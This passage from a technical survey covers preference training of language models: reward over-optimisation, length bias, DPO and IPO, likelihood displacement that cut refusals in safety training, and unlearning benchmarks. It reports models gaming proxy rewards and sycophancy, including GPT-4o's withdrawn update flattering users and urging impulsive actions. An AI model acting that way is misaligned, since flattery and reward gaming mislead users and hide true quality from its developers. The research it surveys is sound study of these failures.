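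| | Probability of third answer | Average reward | Average true quality | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

At first, probability moves mainly from the second answer to the first, and quality improves. Stronger optimisation then moves probability to the third answer, the worst of the three, while the reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

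Errors in a reward do damage when they score bad answers higher than good ones. A constant added to every score is harmless, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

### The scaling curves

Measuring the effects of over-optimisation precisely with human judges would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion weights, against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

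They optimised the proxy score with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which does not change the weights. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the trainer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, policy first, from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed

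$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$ well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

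For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed nearly the same across reward model sizes while $b$ shrank, so the gold score peaked higher and later. A 6-billion-weight policy started with a better gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not.

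Reinforcement learning also produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same KL value doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation with both methods.

The curves show averages, and results for single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the sample with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top sample out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top sample's answer was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

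Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold score, by a fraction

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the proxy's rise. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to extrapolation: a pattern that held among the training answers, such as longer answers being better, stops holding further out.

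Their experiment uses the gold model to define what is good, so it leaves out the errors that human labellers make when they choose answers that only look good.

### How far to go with a given amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much drift a given number of comparisons can justify. In their simplified model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

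$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 7.6, so a KL budget above 7.6 doesn't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 to the useful budget. The limit levels off instead of falling because it applies to the best possible use of the data, but a policy that continues to be optimised against the proxy can do worse.

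The study tested how the best gold score depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-weight gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to $\sqrt{\log M}$ to distinguish the two, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the larger proxies better when the labels had no noise. The study used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of a trained policy, and it used no human preferences, so the formula alone isn't enough to decide when to stop training.

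### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

A KL penalty is meant to limit damage by keeping the policy close to the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close and still do a lot of damage. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The reward can be written as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result of optimising it depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above $t$, written $\bar F(t)$, eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-st}$ with $s > 0$.

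Now take a policy that produces answers with rewards above $t$ a fraction $c/t$ of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Those answers alone add at least $c$ to the average reward. Their cost in KL divergence is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

For $c = 10$, the totals are:

| Threshold $t$ | KL if $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | KL if $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
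|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the extra reward while staying close to the reference model, by very rarely giving answers whose reward is far too high. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can't have much better average quality than the reference model, so the reward can grow without limit while quality stays where it was. The proof doesn't need $V$ and $X$ to be independent.

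If both are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. They worry more about trainers who hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments.

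They also checked whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, and found little sign of it. When Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normal. In tests on random tokens, a smaller reward model's scores looked light-tailed, and the results for Starling were ambiguous. An automated search for token sequences that the reward model overrates raised the score only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, and Llama would almost never produce the sequence it found. Using that sequence 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

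This is good evidence against the extreme case for these models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. But if light tails were enough to prevent over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues shouldn't have seen quality fall. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is that error and quality aren't independent. Suppose the reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers and scores all others correctly. Selecting for very high reward then selects mediocre answers, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case but not this one.

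### Ensembles, early stopping and fresh comparisons

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same comparisons. Their scores tend to differ most on unfamiliar answers, so a trainer can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found no over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling with either rule. Using the plain average still led to over-optimisation when 25% of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, the two rules reduced the problem, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

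Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three output layers and got gold scores similar to those of three full models.

Early stopping takes even less compute. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. It is consistent with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that a run without any penalty got poor ratings, because such a run may go too far. It is harder to know when to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so the trainer needs another way to judge quality.

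Collecting new human comparisons during training addresses the reward model's extrapolation directly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. If people had compared some of those answers partway through, retraining the reward model on their judgements could have corrected the error.

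Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a trainer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, retraining the reward model before each, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

Compared with one round, two rounds add $0.69\,bd$ and four add $1.39\,bd$, so each further round helps less. This prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ don't change between rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues that agrees with it, in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought diminishing gains.

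### Length

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share, and people's preference for longer answers can cause such an error. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT (general questions, human labels), Stack (technical questions, upvotes) and RLCD (conversations, automatically generated preferences). They grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

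| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length in tokens, SFT to PPO | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against SFT, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT data slightly favoured longer answers, and the gains from a reward model trained on it came almost entirely from length. A reward based only on length, with a target to stop answers growing indefinitely, did about as well as the learned one.

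The win rates come from simulated judges built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves favour long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the results, since picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The length-only runs also kept the KL penalty, and without it their win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%. The penalty may have pushed the policy towards longer answers with real content instead of repetition.

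No remedy worked on all three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT brought the average length down to 120 tokens, but the answers then won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, worked very well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

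Surface features still cause trouble in 2026. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model with GRPO against a proxy reward. On 320 held-out examples, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while answers gained 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Much of the damage came early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test of 84 examples dropped from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007. (Training software often logs this figure per token, so the divergence over a whole answer may be much larger.)

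### Flattery learned from ratings

People also like to be agreed with. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

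*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* looked for a cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's preference data. It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then predicted from those features which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

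Optimising against the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others. Best-of-n sampling gave more truthful answers when the researchers added an explicit request for truthfulness to the preference model's input. More truthful answers had therefore been available, but the original scoring had not selected them.

Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, from pretraining through SFT and preference training to release. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every post-trained one. The post-trained models included some that had gone through only SFT, so preference ratings can't fully explain the behaviour.

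### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the model overly flattering and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

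The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

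Before the launch, the evidence looked like this:

- Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, where a small number of users tried the new model, they seemed to like it.
- No deployment test measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI launched the update anyway, mainly because users responded well in A/B tests. These tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their metrics, and the new reward was based on the same kind of rating. The tests were therefore partly measuring the proxy, which over-optimisation pushes up.

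The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

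## 2023 to 2025: preference losses that do without reinforcement learning

InstructGPT-style training needs four models and a loop that generates answers, scores them and updates the policy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that training can target the same KL-penalised optimum with a single supervised loss on the preference comparisons. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training.

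### From the optimum to a loss

The earlier derivation of the best policy $\pi^*$ included this expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

In RLHF, the trainer fits $r$ first and then searches for $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues instead put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

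$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

For the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, define the implicit reward $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and let $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ be its values for the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Using $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

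$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)$$

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Every policy is the KL-penalised optimum for its own implicit reward $\hat r$, so fitting that reward to the comparisons also finds the best policy for it.

The earlier example with three answers, whose rewards were 0, 1 and 2, confirms the algebra. At $\beta = 1$, the logarithms of the ratios between each answer's probability under the optimum and under the reference model are about −0.84, 0.16 and 1.16. Each is below the true reward by $\log Z = \log 2.326 \approx 0.84$, so the gaps between them are still 1.

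### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT gradient for the preferred answer. The second is the negative of the SFT gradient for the rejected answer, and it lowers that answer's probability. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ weights the pair. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight rises towards 1 if the policy comes to order the pair wrongly and falls towards 0 as it orders the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

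The penalty weight $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves before a pair has little influence on training. A pair's weight drops to 0.1 once the gap in implicit reward reaches 2.2. At that point, the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one has grown ninefold since the start of training if $\beta = 1$, and about 3.5 billion times if $\beta = 0.1$. Over an answer of 100 tokens, the larger increase is a factor of about 1.25 per token.

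### Why ordinary fine-tuning software is enough

Both answers in a pair are fixed text, so the trainer only has to compute their probabilities and send the gradient back through the network, as in SFT. AdamW, learning-rate schedules, clipping and LoRA all work unchanged. The reference model never changes, so the trainer can compute its probabilities once, before training begins. With a LoRA adapter, switching it off gives the reference model without loading a second copy.

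DPO did well in its first tests. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. In a test of writing positive film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had the true reward function. But the largest models had about 6 billion weights, and the PPO baseline was not always strong. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used an existing PPO model and could not find a setting in which it beat the base model.

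Unlike RLHF, DPO does not sample new answers from the model during training. An answer that appears in no comparison is therefore never scored, and its probability changes only as a side effect of training on other answers.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Since the loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4, the rejected answer 0.4 and everything else 0.2. One policy changes these to 0.72, 0.072 and 0.208. Another changes them to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78, halving the probability of the preferred answer. Both policies make the preferred answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, so at $\beta = 1$ both have a loss of 0.095.

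Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call this drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, because the probability went to variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

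This can happen because of the geometry of the network's last layer. The layer scores each token by multiplying a hidden vector summarising the text so far by that token's vector. In a simplified case, the token vectors lie on a single line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To raise "No" relative to "Never", training has to increase the hidden value. Increasing it by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The loss falls, but the model becomes more likely to answer "Yes".

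Longer answers behave similarly. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, $\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores varying between groups. The preferred answers' probability fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Earlier work had suggested that the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other would predict the fall, but it did not.

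This matters most for safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answer prevented the drop. Leaving the loss unchanged and training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals more.

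### Preferences without a limit, and IPO's reply

A second problem comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If 80% of people prefer one answer, the model fits with a reward gap of 1.39, but if everyone prefers it, the gap must be infinite. Most datasets contain one judgement per pair, so every preference looks unanimous, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out that the KL penalty then has no effect on the optimum. If one of two answers always wins, the best policy under DPO gives the other zero probability for any value of $\beta$.

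RLHF has the same flaw in theory. In practice, trainers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores from becoming extreme, so the policy trained on those scores stays closer to the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

IPO instead sets a target for the gap in implicit reward between the two answers, $z = \hat r_w - \hat r_l$. The losses for DPO, IPO and an older method called SLiC are all functions of $z$. The last three columns of the table give the rate at which each loss falls as $z$ grows, and a negative rate means that training reduces $z$.

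| | Loss | Push at $z = 0$ | Push at $z = 2$ | Push at $z = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With two answers that the reference model rates equally, IPO's optimum gives the unanimous winner a probability of $\sigma(1/\beta)$, which is 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 52% at $\beta = 10$, so a stronger penalty again means a smaller change. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who write the penalty weight as $\tau = \beta/2$, confirmed the difference from DPO by training tiny policies over three answers with Adam. Where one answer won all its comparisons, DPO moved all the probability to it at every penalty weight they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

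*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, because its target is fixed, IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly. At $\beta = 0.2$, the target multiplies the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's by $e^5$, about 148. If the reference model made the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer remains nearly seven times as likely after perfect training. IPO also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, since it too depends only on the gap between the two answers, and Razin and colleagues observed the same falls in likelihood with it.

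Other losses change other parts of DPO. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) surveys several: KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, SimPO removes the reference model, and ORPO adds preference learning to SFT. NPO, an unlearning method, keeps only the part of the DPO loss that lowers an answer's probability.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

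DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarising Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights at seven values of $\beta$, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. With a weak KL penalty, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

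The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$ with $d$ the square root of the KL divergence, also fit these win rates. A quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the fit isn't strong evidence for that formula. The 1-billion-weight model over-optimised almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other two losses did, and at 6.9 billion weights its win rate showed little or no decline.

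Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the answers missing from the data. Suppose the reference model rates A and B equally, one person prefers A to B, and another prefers B to A. A policy that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each minimises the DPO loss. So does a policy that gives them 0.001 each and puts the remaining 0.998 on an answer C that nobody has judged. In real training, answers share the network's weights, which rules out many such solutions, but the loss itself does not exclude them.

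The decline is also hard to notice from the training figures. Neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly correlated much with the win rate among models of the same size. To detect the decline, a trainer has to generate answers and have someone judge them.

The same experiments suggest that moderate likelihood displacement is normal in summarisation. Trainers usually begin with SFT on the preferred answers, so the average log-ratio on those answers is roughly $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$, which must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Win rates at first improved as the log-ratio fell and got worse only later. Whether displacement is harmful depends on which answers gain the probability, as the refusal experiment showed.

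### Online against offline training

Online training is on-policy, while offline training uses a fixed set of answers. To isolate this difference, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same IPO loss for both in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. The preference model that labelled the online answers was trained on the same comparisons as the offline version, so online training had no extra human judgements. It still had a higher win rate at equal KL divergence on four datasets, and a higher peak win rate, even though the offline results pooled many settings and the online results used only one. Both versions eventually over-optimised.

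Tang and colleagues also found that the offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing good answers. This fits the example with answer C, since a policy can order every pair in the dataset correctly even when most of the answers it generates are not in the dataset. Online training corrects the answers that the policy generates.

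Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how recent the answers used for training need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of optimiser steps between updates to the weights of the model that generated the answers. The offline version also trained on the model's own answers, but generated them all before the first step. An automatic check separated right answers from wrong ones for mathematics, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt for general instructions. They also ran GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt.

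| | Math500 (% correct) | NuminaMath (% correct) | AlpacaEval (% wins) | Arena-Hard (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

GPT-4o judged the answers for the last two columns, and the AlpacaEval figure is corrected for length. Online DPO gained nearly twice as much as offline DPO on Math500 and about four times as much on AlpacaEval. Its differences from GRPO in mathematics are within the margin of error. These results suggest that much of offline DPO's shortfall comes from training on stale answers and little from the DPO loss function. The comparison is not fully controlled, because in some runs the reference model was updated along with the generator,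 and it covers only one starting model.

The generator did not need the latest weights at every step. In mathematics, copying the trained model's weights to the generator only every 100 steps still gave 58.9% on Math500, and the generator can work through many prompts in parallel between copies. On general instructions, the same interval made training too unstable.

Online DPO brings back some of the overhead and some of the failures of RLHF. The overhead returns because it needs a generator and something to score the answers. Answers to general instructions grew longer because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher. In mathematics, runs that kept the original reference model were more likely to collapse into very short answers.

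Some runs also diverged suddenly, and Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising $\varepsilon$, the small constant in Adam's denominator. A steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ produces 99% of a full step when $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, but only about 1% when $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$. They suspect that the usual, smaller value causes large, noisy updates where the loss is nearly flat. This is plausible because DPO's gradient shrinks as the policy learns to order its pairs, but they did not isolate the cause.

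### Use in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO and GRPO as the gold standard for aligning language models, and Razin and colleagues had already cited Llama 3 as a successful use of direct preference training. DPO's variants have not replaced it in research. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, from August 2026, keeps the standard DPO loss so that any improvement must come from its choice of pairs. DPO is therefore a common baseline, but these papers don't establish how many released models rely on it or how many of those use fresh answers.

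## 2022 to 2024: unlearning as training with the sign reversed

DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another. In unlearning, a developer has text that the model should no longer produce, such as a private address, a copyrighted novel or information that would help someone build a weapon, but usually has no better text to put in its place.

Research on unlearning in language models began with privacy concerns. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, cite the chatbot Iruda, whose makers faced a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people demand the deletion of their data.

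### The ideal and the common form

The surest way to remove data is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set. This retrained model is the ideal for most research on unlearning, but each deletion request would require another full training run. Legal deadlines also limit how long developers can save requests up. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. GDPR gives the developer 30 days to meet each request, so the developer would have to retrain twice.

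Researchers therefore start from the existing model and fine-tune it to behave like the retrained one. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the usual objective as

$$L(\theta) = L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

The forget loss $L_f$ falls as the model forgets, and the retain loss $L_r$ is usually ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Most methods differ mainly in $L_f$.

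### Gradient ascent

Jang and colleagues used the simplest forget loss, which is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed:

$$L_f(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its cross-entropy loss on the forget text, which makes that text less likely. Jang and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion weights, using 200-token passages that other researchers had found easy to extract. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model completed it no better than text it had never seen.

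The larger models reached this point with little or no damage to their performance on 13 other tests. On one of them, LAMBADA, the largest model's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 70.1% in the most extreme case. Forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, but working through them in smaller groups did less.

The weakness of this loss is that it has no lower bound, whereas ordinary cross-entropy can't go below zero. The reversed loss is −4.6 when the text has a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, and every further tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.3. The gradient with respect to the logit of the token to be forgotten has size $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's probability. It shrinks in ordinary training as $p$ approaches 1, but grows in gradient ascent as $p$ approaches 0, so it is largest on text that the model has already forgotten. Training therefore keeps changing weights that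 the model also uses for everything else.

### TOFU, a test where retraining is cheap

Measuring how close a method comes to the ideal requires a retrained model for comparison. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a test in which retraining takes little compute. It uses 200 fictional authors generated by GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these authors appear in no model's pretraining data, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining authors gives the ideal directly.

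The truth ratio for a question about a forgotten author is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, all adjusted for length. A model trained on facts about the author might give the wrong answers an average probability of 0.1 and the right answer 0.4, for a ratio of 0.25. A model never trained on those facts might give 0.2 to both, for a ratio of 1. If unlearning goes too far and cuts the right answer to 0.01 while the wrong answers stay at 0.2, the ratio rises to 20, which also distinguishes the model from one that was never trained on the author.

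Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model. A value above 0.05 counts as success because the test has found no significant difference. But the test becomes more sensitive with more questions. With two authors there are 40 questions, and the two cumulative distributions must differ by about 0.30 at some point for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a difference of about 0.10 is enough. A method that leaves a gap of 0.2 therefore passes the smallest task and fails the largest, so forgetting two authors seems easier partly because the test is less sensitive with fewer questions.

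TOFU's other score, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine results on real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors. A harmonic mean drops sharply if any one result is poor. For example, eight results of 0.6 and one of 0.01 give a model utility of 0.08.

### Collapse, and the retain loss that couldn't prevent it

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on TOFU. Utility quickly fell to zero and the model produced gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, because a model retrained without the forgotten text still assigns it some probability, while gradient ascent keeps pushing that probability down. On the two-author task, the best point came at the sixth optimiser step. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop. Developers can't use forget quality in practice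 either, since measuring it requires the retrained model.

Gradient difference adds a retain loss:

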